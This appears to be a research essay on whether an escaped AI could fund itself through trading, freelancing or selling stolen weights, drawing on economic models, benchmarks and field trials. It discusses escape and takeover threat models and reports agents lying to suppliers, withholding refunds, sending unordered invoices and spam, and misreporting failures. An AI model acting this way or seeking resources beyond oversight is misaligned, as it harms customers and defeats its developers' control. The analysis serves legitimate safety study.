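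When a large trader buys, it pushes the price up before it has finished buying, which reduces its profit. Renaissance therefore kept its Medallion fund at around $10 billion by paying profits out instead of reinvesting them. The AI would run into the same limit with its most profitable strategies, and could then only move on to larger markets where returns are lower.

The revenue of the biggest trading firms gives a rough idea of how much money is available from trading. In 2024, Jane Street made about $20.5 billion in net trading revenue and Citadel Securities about $9.7 billion, before paying staff and most other costs. If an AI somehow took all of this, it could run about 1.7 million copies at $2 an hour each, or about 160,000 at $22. Split among 300 million copies, it would be about $100 each per year, while running one copy for a year costs $17,520 even at the lower rate. An AI that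 took a hundredth of the two firms' revenue would have about $300 million a year, which would be a lot of money for a few thousand copies.

More copies may not find many more trades, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. When Anthropic gave its nine research agents no separate starting points, they quickly settled on similar approaches and made much less progress. The agents' best method showed no statistically significant benefit when Anthropic tried it on a larger model in its own training system. Anthropic observed that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with. Trading strategies often fail in the same way, by fitting past prices and then losing money on new ones.

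### The largest sellers of AI work

OpenAI and Anthropic sell far more AI work than any gig platform handles. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had topped $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Both relied on unnamed sources, so the combined total of about $135 billion is uncertain.

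That sum would pay for about 7.7 million copies at $2 an hour, or 700,000 at $22. Running 300 million copies would cost $5.3 trillion a year at the lower rate, nearly forty times the two companies' revenue. Karnofsky's full population could therefore support itself only if AI already did a large part of the economy's work. The market is growing quickly, so a limit based on 2026 revenue may soon be too low. But much of the growth goes to companies that can advertise, sign contracts and take responsibility for mistakes, which a rogue AI can do only through someone else.

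These sums look small compared with what the industry spends on hardware. OpenAI and its partners priced their Stargate project at $500 billion for 10 gigawatts of data centers, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. An AI that made $1.1 billion a year would need 45 years to pay for a one-gigawatt site. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, adds up the four companies' plans for the year as of their first-quarter results. At that rate, they spend $1.1 billion in a little over 13 hours.

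An AI with that income could not outbid such companies for hardware, but it could be dangerous in the way Karnofsky describes without a gigawatt site. One year's profit would buy about 37,000 chips at $30,000 each, or pay 11,000 people salaries of $100,000. By comparison, the lone AI in his restricted-deployment scenario starts with only a few human allies.

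## Economic theory on competition from lawful AI labor

The main economic objection to the idea that a rogue AI could get rich by working is that it would have to compete with lawful AI labor. In the earlier calculations, the price of an hour's work fell only because the rogue AI added copies of itself, but lawful companies can add copies of their own AIs too. If anyone can rent AI labor as good as the rogue AI's, competition pushes the price of that labor down towards the cost of running it, and the rogue AI earns almost nothing per copy, however few copies it has.

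### Why free entry removes the margin

A market has free entry when new sellers can join it on the same terms as existing ones. Suppose a kind of office work sells for $30 an hour. If a lawful company can run a copy of an AI for $2 an hour and sell half of the copy's time, each hour sold costs the company $4 and earns a profit of $26. Other companies enter the market and undercut each other until the price falls to about $4, when a newcomer would make no profit.

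In the terms of the earnings formula, lawful sellers with a running cost of c₁ who sell a share u₁ of their hours push the price down to c₁ ÷ u₁. A rogue AI with cost c and share u makes a profit only if

c ÷ u < c₁ ÷ u₁

To make a profit, a rogue AI must spend less on each hour it sells than its lawful rivals do. If it pays $3 for each hour it runs but sells only 30% of those hours, each hour sold costs it $10, and at a price of $4 it loses $6. Even a very productive AI can earn nothing, because its profit depends on how it compares with its competitors.

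Prices take time to fall this far. While AI copies are scarce, people still do most of the work, and their wages keep prices high.

### What the economists' models predict

The economist Robin Hanson applied an early version of the argument to copied human minds, most fully in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). If employers can cheaply copy a skilled worker as software, the supply of such workers has almost no limit, and wages fall to about what it costs to make and run one more copy. Wages would fall this far even if most copies refused to work for so little, because employers would make more copies of the few that accepted.

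*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a similar result for AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks that differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over the simplest tasks first. Up to a certain level of automation, workers remain scarce and wages stay high. Past that level, an extra machine is worth as much as an extra worker, so wages fall to what a machine earns, even though some tasks still need people. Wages can keep rising only if enough tasks remain too complex for machines.

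They also find that compute may earn very high returns at first, and that it may take a long time to build enough of it to bring these returns down. The returns would go to whoever owns the hardware, so a rogue AI that rents its servers would pay them to someone else.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a formula for the final wage. If α is the compute needed to replace an hour of a person's work, and A is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce, the wage settles at A × α once AI does that work too. Restrepo doesn't discuss rogue AIs, but the formula extends to them. A rogue copy that needs α′ units of compute for the same hour's work receives A × α and uses up compute worth A × α′, so its margin is

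A × (α − α′)

The margin is zero if the rogue AI is exactly as efficient as the lawful systems and negative if it is less efficient. Owning the chips doesn't change this, because the AI could have earned A × α′ by renting them to someone else. It would then have an income, but from owning the chips rather than from its labor.

Restrepo describes two ways of reaching this point. In the first, AI becomes able to do the work early, but compute is so valuable elsewhere that people keep doing the work until running the AI costs no more than their wages. A rogue AI would make little profit in this case, because it would pay the same high price for compute. In the second, compute is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet. Workers with a scarce skill earn a premium, which disappears once software can do the last of their tasks. A seller who had that software first could collect the premium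 until others had it too. Restrepo's model has no such seller, because every firm adopts new software at the same time.

Compute would probably be scarce at first. Restrepo puts the world's peak computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, which is enough for at most 100,000 brains. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations a second for each copy, the same capacity could run 10 million copies, still few compared with billions of human workers.

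Two later papers change Restrepo's assumptions in ways that matter to an AI without a body or a reputation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) allows physical tasks to need far more compute than mental ones. If they do, people may keep doing them for a long time, and the price of a rogue AI's work would fall while the price of the human help it buys would not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth depends less on the cost of automation than on the cost of having people check the results. Companies that can vouch for their work should therefore keep earning more for it than an anonymous AI. But the paper also warns of AI work that only looks useful, and a dishonest seller could profit by selling it to clients who don't check.

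### Which advantages competition leaves intact

| How a rogue AI differs from lawful sellers | Effect on its margin | What happens under free entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer hosting, without bulk discounts | Lowers it | Persists |
| No brand or contracts | Lowers it, because fewer hours sell | Persists where clients can't easily check the work |
| Aging model | Lowers it, because newer models do more for the same money | Gets worse with each new release |
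| No owner taking profit | None, but it can reinvest everything | Disappears, because lawful owners make no extra profit either |
| No fee to the model's developer | Raises it | Lasts until an equally good model is free to use |
| Does work that lawful systems refuse | Raises it | Lasts while few other outlaws can do it |

The rogue AI's handicaps persist because lawful sellers' costs set the price, so any extra cost reduces its margin. It also faces competition for work that lawful AIs refuse, including from criminals who have removed the safeguards from an ordinary model.

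Developers will stop training leading models unless customers eventually cover the high cost of training. Free entry can therefore push the price of a leading model down to its running cost plus a developer's fee that covers a share of the training cost, but not below that for long. An AI that escapes with its own weights pays the running cost but not the fee.

Suppose a lawful seller pays a developer $10 an hour for an agent. Of that, $4 covers compute and $6 goes to training, staff and profit. If clients pay $10, a rogue AI that spends $7 an hour on hosting makes $3 on each hour it sells. Once another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, the price falls towards $4, at which the rogue AI would lose $3 an hour.

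### The weights as valuable property

A rogue AI could also sell its weights instead of its labor. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) consider an AI called Alice that escapes from Alpha, the company that trained it for $1 trillion. They doubt that Alice could outcompete Alpha just by avoiding the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI do what its developer wants, because Alpha would begin with 100 to 1,000,000 times more resources.

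They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The employee has one ten-thousandth of the fund's money, and would need 13 years to catch up even if that money doubled relative to the fund's every year. But an employee who knows the fund's secret trading strategies may take closer to 10% of its value. Alice is in the same position, because much of Alpha's expected revenue depends on the weights.

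Alice could therefore sell the weights to a competitor called Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits, and that Beta wins 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta, but multiplying their highest assumptions gives only $750 billion.

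They also expect this market to become a sizable part of the world's wealth. If investors see AGI coming, they will bid up the price of researchers and hardware until training a powerful model returns perhaps three times its cost rather than thirty. The value of the stolen weights rises as the world invests more in AI.

Ben Pace, commenting on the post, doubted that a second seller would only halve the profits, since two sellers can undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu agreed that perfect competition would have this effect in theory, and that software costs very little to copy. He had looked for data on what happens in practice and found none. If competition left a twentieth of the monopoly profits instead of half, the weights would be worth $5 billion to $75 billion. Each sale of the weights would also add a competitor, making the next sale worth less.

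Other commenters objected to measuring the contest in resources at all. Donald Hobson pointed out that money can remain in a company's name while someone else benefits from it, and that an AI might win with an invention that needs only common laboratory equipment. Daniel Kokotajlo noted that the copy of Alice still working for Alpha could refuse to help or quietly undermine Alpha's plans. The invention would require an AI well above human level, but Kokotajlo's point applies at human level because a disloyal employee doesn't need to be unusually intelligent to do damage.

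Another commenter argued that firms can grow much faster by attracting other people's money than by reinvesting their own profits, citing the asset manager BlackRock. A rogue AI with good trading strategies could try this, but investors would have to trust whoever represented it.

Alpha's larger resources matter because they let it train a better model next year, which the rogue AI can't do. They don't prevent the rogue AI from making a living, since a small firm can be profitable next to a giant.

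### How long a head start lasts

Stolen weights keep their value only until others can get a model that is as good. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were about three months behind the best closed models on average. A buyer of stolen weights would therefore be paying mainly for a lead of about three months. If the weights let a company take a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales for those three months, the company would gain about $3.4 billion in revenue, but it would have to pay for compute and take on legal risk. That is far less than Xu and Shulman's figures, but it would still be a large sum for an AI with no money.

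The price of a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token of matching a given test score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year.

The table applies these rates to the earlier example of a copy that costs $2 an hour to run and sells 30% of its time. The price starts at $30 an hour and falls at a steady rate, and the margin reaches zero at $6.67. In the last column, the AI starts with ten copies and spends all its profit on new ones, each of which needs a month's rent of $1,460 in advance.

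| Yearly fall in price | Days until the margin is zero | Total profit per copy | Copies at the end, from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 250 | $15,900 | 540,000 |
| 40-fold | 149 | $9,500 | 6,600 |
| 900-fold | 81 | $5,100 | 340 |

No copy earns enough to buy $30,000 of hardware for another, so an AI that ran only on hardware it owned would never double its number of copies. Renting allows fast growth, but in the middle row the AI ends up with about $9.6 million in prepaid rent and 6,600 copies that no longer make a profit. The 540,000 copies in the top row are unrealistic because the market for gig work would be full long before the AI reached that number.

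The table probably underestimates the length of the period. If newer models use more tokens, the cost of a job falls less than token prices do. The rogue AI could also adopt some published methods for running its own model more cheaply, and clients may be slow to demand lower prices.

### Prices and demand on gig platforms

Records from Upwork suggest that clients have indeed been slow. GigRadar (2026), a vendor's analysis, found that fixed-price jobs under $500 fell by 12.9% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the median price fell by only 28 cents, to $74.62. One quarter's change could be seasonal, and demand for expensive hourly work also fell. But if AI is behind the decline, it reduces the share of hours a seller can fill rather than the price of each hour, which hurts the margin just as much.

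Some of the missing clients may be doing the work themselves. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) reports that 57.5% of surveyed American consumers who needed digital or creative work did it themselves with AI, while only 19.1% paid someone. A rogue AI would compete with these potential clients as well as with other sellers. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* reports that clients had asked 28.7% of digital freelancers to lower their rates because AI could do the job more cheaply. That figure comes from only 144 freelancers, and more of them reported an increase in work over the past year than a decrease.

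Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Profiles, education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who gets hired, while the posted hourly rate became a better one. In such a market, lacking credentials would hurt an anonymous AI less, but it would have to compete harder on price.

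Demand is growing for work that involves AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), the study found that fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same line of work and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hired freelancers also worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. These associations don't show that adding AI to a project caused any of the difference, but they are consistent with clients ordering more work at nearly the same hourly price.

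Pay for simple and complex freelance work seems to be diverging. Upwork (2026) reported that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Freelancers who did more complex work with AI earned 45% more than the year before. Upwork has an interest in making freelancing look attractive, but free entry would produce the same pattern, because many people can sell simple AI output while far fewer can combine it with expert knowledge and take responsibility for the result. A skilled rogue AI might have the knowledge but would find it hard to take responsibility for its work.

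### Bidding against ordinary users for hosting

In online debates during 2026, sceptics argued that self-funding agents would also lose the competition for servers. Leading AI companies buy hardware in bulk and run the best models on it, so they can get more out of each chip than a rogue AI with an older or smaller model. An agent that rents its compute would have to outbid these companies and their customers. One sceptic argued that GPT-3 would probably have made its owner a millionaire in 2011, but that a business relying on it today would quickly lose to rivals with current models.

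Some replied that models keep getting cheaper to run, so capable agents will eventually run on ordinary computers. The sceptics answered that frontier models will also have improved by then, and that an agent's earnings depend on how it compares with its rivals. Others replied that rogue agents might steal compute, or rent it from criminals with hidden hardware who accept cryptocurrency. These agents could survive without outbidding anyone in the lawful market, though expensive hardware would be harder to steal because owners watch it more closely.

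The sceptics' argument is strong when chips are scarce, because rents rise until only the most profitable uses can pay them. It is weaker when suppliers can build more, since rents then stay near the cost of hardware and power, and less profitable users pay the same rate as everyone else. Many businesses with modest profits rent servers without having to outbid Google. A rogue AI could do the same if its work covered the rent and a supplier accepted it as a customer.

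### When there is a profitable period

A rogue AI can earn well from a kind of work before everyone can rent the ability to do it, but only if four conditions hold. Its model must be better or cheaper to run than anything outsiders can rent or download, or lawful sellers must be paying a developer's fee that exceeds the rogue AI's extra costs. Compute must be plentiful enough that the cost of renting it doesn't absorb the gain. Clients must be willing to buy from a seller with no reputation, and the AI must find enough of them within a few months.

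An AI meets the first condition best if its model is unreleased when it escapes. If the developer has already released the same model, lawful copies compete with the AI from the first day, and it can profit only from avoiding the developer's fee and from doing work those copies refuse.

Restricting the release of powerful models can therefore make an escape more profitable, as in Karnofsky's "dry tinder" scenario. One sceptic in the hosting debate made an exception for this case. A two-year restriction would give an escaped AI far more time than the 81 to 250 days in the table.

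## Controlled tests of paid work by AI systems

Whether a copy makes money depends partly on how often clients accept its work, and controlled tests estimate this for existing models. Researchers give an AI a job that a professional has done or could do, and experts usually judge whether the result is good enough. The models tested so far fail at much of what skilled people do remotely, so they are not roughly human-level. Their scores indicate how close current systems are to supporting themselves, but don't set an upper limit on what a human-level AI could earn.

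### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test that comes closest to ordinary freelancing. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, music and web apps.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects worth a total of $143,991. The researchers collected 550 projects from experienced Upwork freelancers and kept those that were complete, professional and reproducible. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must return finished work. Three trained evaluators compare this work with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. A project that is almost finished counts as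 a failure.

When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Among failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, the most common fault, and 35.7% were incomplete.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 projects. The US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators could cover the other 22, and it would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all of them. Fable 5 still leads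 the leaderboard, which has no scores for later models such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement may come from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the right software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized their drafts. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the researchers had extended the time limit and added software, so those two changes can't explain most of the rise. Epoch AI's catalog entry *Remote Labor Index* labels the benchmark "Not enough info", which Epoch AI uses when it can't reach a verdict on a benchmark's quality.

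### What one attempt earns

Dividing $143,991 by 240 gives an average price of about $600 per project. If Fable 5 collected the full price whenever it succeeded and nothing otherwise, it would earn

15.8% × $600 ≈ $95 per attempt

The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, because its tokens cost more, and gave the other two new models $50. Agents in the original test had $30. The table shows what each would earn if every attempt used its whole budget.

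| Agent | Success rate | Revenue per attempt | Budget cap | Result at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $15.00 | $30 | −$15.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $37.50 | $50 | −$12.50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50.00 | $50 | $0.00 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95.00 | $150 | −$55.00 |

Fable 5 succeeds about twice as often as Opus 4.8 but has three times the budget, so it does worse financially if every attempt uses its full budget. But the budget caps overstate the cost, since the Center for AI Safety set them high enough for most attempts to finish below them. Fable 5 would make a profit if its average attempt cost less than $95.

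These are also customer prices, which a rogue AI with its own weights wouldn't pay. In the earlier example of a developer's fee, compute made up $4 of a $10 price. At that ratio, an attempt that costs a customer $150 would cost the rogue AI $60, and the AI would make $35 on average.

An AI with little money could go broke even if its attempts were profitable on average. With $600, it could pay for ten attempts at $60 each. If each attempt had an independent 15.8% chance of success, it would fail all ten about 18% of the time.

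The $95 figure also depends on Fable 5 succeeding as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The median project cost $200, so a few expensive ones account for much of the total. If all of Fable 5's successes had been $200 projects, it would have earned about $32 per attempt. Scale Labs defines a measure that would show the actual amount, "dollars earned", which is the combined original price of the projects an agent completes, but its ranking shows only success rates.

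Indirect evidence suggests that the successful projects were not all low-paid. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates are level or slightly higher for projects that take people longer, and Brand and Burnham note that longer projects generally paid freelancers more. But the early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, and some of those jobs may pay little.

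### Choosing jobs and checking the results

The RLI requires an agent to attempt every project, but an AI working for itself could pick the ones that suit it. If Fable 5 could skip half of the projects without losing any successes, its success rate would double to 31.6% and its revenue per attempt would double to about $190.

To do this, it would need to know what it is good at, and current models are poor judges of finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older agents' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. One project required a bathroom design with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. Spotting this requires opening and inspecting the 3D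 file, which agents do badly.

A freelance AI with the same weakness would judge bad work to be good and send it to clients. The critic agent in the newer tests improves results somewhat, but it uses part of the budget and misses many of the same problems the worker misses.

### Meeting an employer's standard

*How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI in February 2026. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website. OpenAI's Atlas browser did some of it but had trouble with the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole task by the end of 2026, even slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

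Epoch AI expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list 11 tasks for the October edition, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

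In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI scored the models' work against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. Epoch AI would leave a task to a model only if the model scored 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

A seller can't expect 65% of the fee for such work, because an employer would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision. Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures in its report as an important finding about the models it was testing, so a client who relied on the report would have been worse off than one who received nothing.

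Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The open-weight models in the October test struggled even with well-defined tasks, so they would offer less competition to a rogue AI that ran a leading model.

The November edition tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. A research institute may be more demanding than many clients, and 11 tasks are too few to represent office work as a whole.

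### High scores on office tasks

Models do much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or answering a question about a pension plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Other experts did the same tasks, and a third group compared their work with the AI's without knowing which was which. The comparison took about an hour per task, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*.

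Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the experts when OpenAI published GDPval in 2025. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons with them and tied another 14%. OpenAI has since made an internal version with longer assignments, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on v2 than its predecessor. That gain is not comparable with GPT-5.2 Pro's combined 74% on the original test.

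The gap between 74% on GDPval and 15.8% on the RLI is partly due to the type of work. GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the RLI requires video, sound and 3D files, which models handle less well. GDPval also supplies the necessary information in a tidy form, and scores drop when the files are messy. APEX-Agents, which hides the documents needed for banking, consulting and law tasks among irrelevant ones, had a top score of 30% in February 2026. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the best model reached 53.9% in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

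An average GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours. If clients paid $30 an hour and accepted 74% of the results, an AI would earn about $155 per attempt, more than Fable 5 would earn from an average RLI project. But competition from lawful AIs would push the hourly rate down, especially for the tasks current models do best.

Even lawful sellers can't profitably use the best model for every task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. They also criticize tests that choose occupations by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark instead covers fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading.

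Costs can fall quickly, though. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on another professional-work test, Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. At 5% of Fable 5's cap, an attempt at an RLI project would cost $7.50. Even an agent with Manus's original success rate of 2.5% would make a profit at that cost, as long as clients still paid $600 for work so cheap to attempt.

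### Running a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests autonomous agents, designed Vending-Bench in 2025 to measure whether an AI can keep a business going, which single tasks don't show. The AI runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered from these mistakes.

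Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of running a vending machine business and scores the final bank balance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with about $8,000 on average, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. The model was instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, and it lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it never paid. The simulation barely penalized this, whereas real customers can complain or demand their money back.

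OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, was an early attempt to measure AI work in dollars. It used more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, priced at $1 million in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have earned about $403,000, partly by choosing the best of several proposals rather than writing code. Coding models have since improved so much that the figure is mainly of historical interest.

### Finding clients and getting help

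The freelance and office tests assign the AI its jobs, and none requires it to win the order or collect the fee. The RLI also leaves out projects that require talking to the client. If Fable 5 won one job for every 20 proposals, each proposal cost $1, and the platform kept 10% of its earnings, its $95 per attempt would fall to about $66. At its success rate, roughly five out of six clients would also be dissatisfied, and their reviews would make the next order harder to get.

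The tests may also underestimate what current models can earn. An agent in the RLI or GDPval gets one set of instructions and submits one final result, while a real client may answer questions and ask for changes before deciding whether to pay. A rogue AI could also hire someone to correct its work. If a person spent four hours on each project at $25 an hour and raised the success rate from 15.8% to 50%, average revenue would be $300 per attempt. After paying $60 for compute and $100 for the helper, the AI would keep $140 per attempt instead of $35.

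The AI would have to pay the helper before the client paid, so $600 would cover only three attempts instead of ten, but the chance of failing all of them would fall from 18% to 12.5%. The helper could also deal with clients and receive payments under a real name. But a person who can do all this could rent a lawful model and keep the whole profit, so the AI would have to offer something that the lawful model doesn't.

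## Field trials of AI agents told to earn money

A few companies have given AI agents real money and let them deal with real people, to test whether the agents can find customers and get paid. Most of the agents lost money. Some lost it through mistakes that newer models may stop making, while others met obstacles that have little to do with intelligence.

### Starting without customers

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a July 2026 trial in which the company gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a Mac mini, an email address, $350 and a simple iPhone app that was already on sale and had 61 users. The agent had 24 hours to grow the business as much as possible. At the end, the app had 66 users and had earned no new revenue.

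Saul handled the app's code well but decided its time was better spent finding customers. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, partly because websites kept detecting that it was a bot, and login errors at Apple and Meta prevented it from buying ads. It sent the app's test users a lot of email, changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. It also spent $99.50 on a service that supplies testers and set up the campaign so that testers had an incentive to buy the app, which in effect meant paying for its own sales.

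Some of the trouble came from the bank's system for issuing cards, which was broken and which Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested properly. The company puts the loss at $447 in the title of its write-up, although the balances fell by only $99.50. The difference may be the cost of running the model.

Saul's best move was to ask a person for help. It emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and he let it advertise the app on the group's forum. When a bot check blocked Saul from posting, it asked Roberts, who had an ordinary account, to post for it, and he agreed.

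In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reported on a larger trial. Seven leading models each got a computer, $300 in a bank account, an email address, an account with the payment company Stripe, and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing apart from $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself.

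Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked people's public code for problems and emailed the owners free reports. When its email provider cut it off, it switched to sending Stripe invoices, which Stripe emails to customers. It billed strangers $12,350 for unordered checks that it never carried out. Grok sent another $81 in unsolicited invoices. It also collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from the programmers' forum Hacker News and offered to rewrite their résumés. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices.

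Other agents did very little. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

The seven agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent another $360, or roughly $287 for each genuine visitor. In the earnings formula, the share of hours sold was zero, so neither a higher price nor a cheaper model would have produced a profit. Cold email looks especially poor, since 2,797 emails produced no sales. If each email had the same independent chance of producing a sale, the true rate would probably be below about one in 930. But many of the emails went to the same people, so they weren't independent.

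Bottleneck Labs designed, ran and published both trials itself, and a company that tests agents gets attention when the agents fail dramatically. It ran each model only once in the second trial. It reports no comparison with people, who might also earn nothing in three days if they started with an empty inbox and no reputation. But it released the full record of what each agent did, so others can check its account of the trials.

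### A shop with customers in the same building

*Project Vend* (2025) gave the AI a much easier start. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the staff were close by and curious. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system.

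In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and sold snacks and drinks. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it also began taking orders for "specialty metal items". According to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in a month.

Anthropic traced most of the loss to bad pricing and generosity. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also told customers for a while to pay into an account that didn't exist, and once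 insisted that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

For the second phase, Anthropic ran Claudius on newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools that let it see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research the price and delivery time of every new product before answering a customer, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

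Anthropic also added two agents. One made custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. The other, Seymour Cash, was supposed to manage Claudius and enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A rogue AI that used copies of itself as supervisors could have the same problem.

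The improved shop was still easy to exploit. Cash and Claudius were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its whole inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

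Project Vend shows that an AI can make a small trading profit when it has willing customers and suitable tools. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from a better model. The shop also had a lot of free help, since Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves and a person had to approve every purchase.

### A shop on a public street

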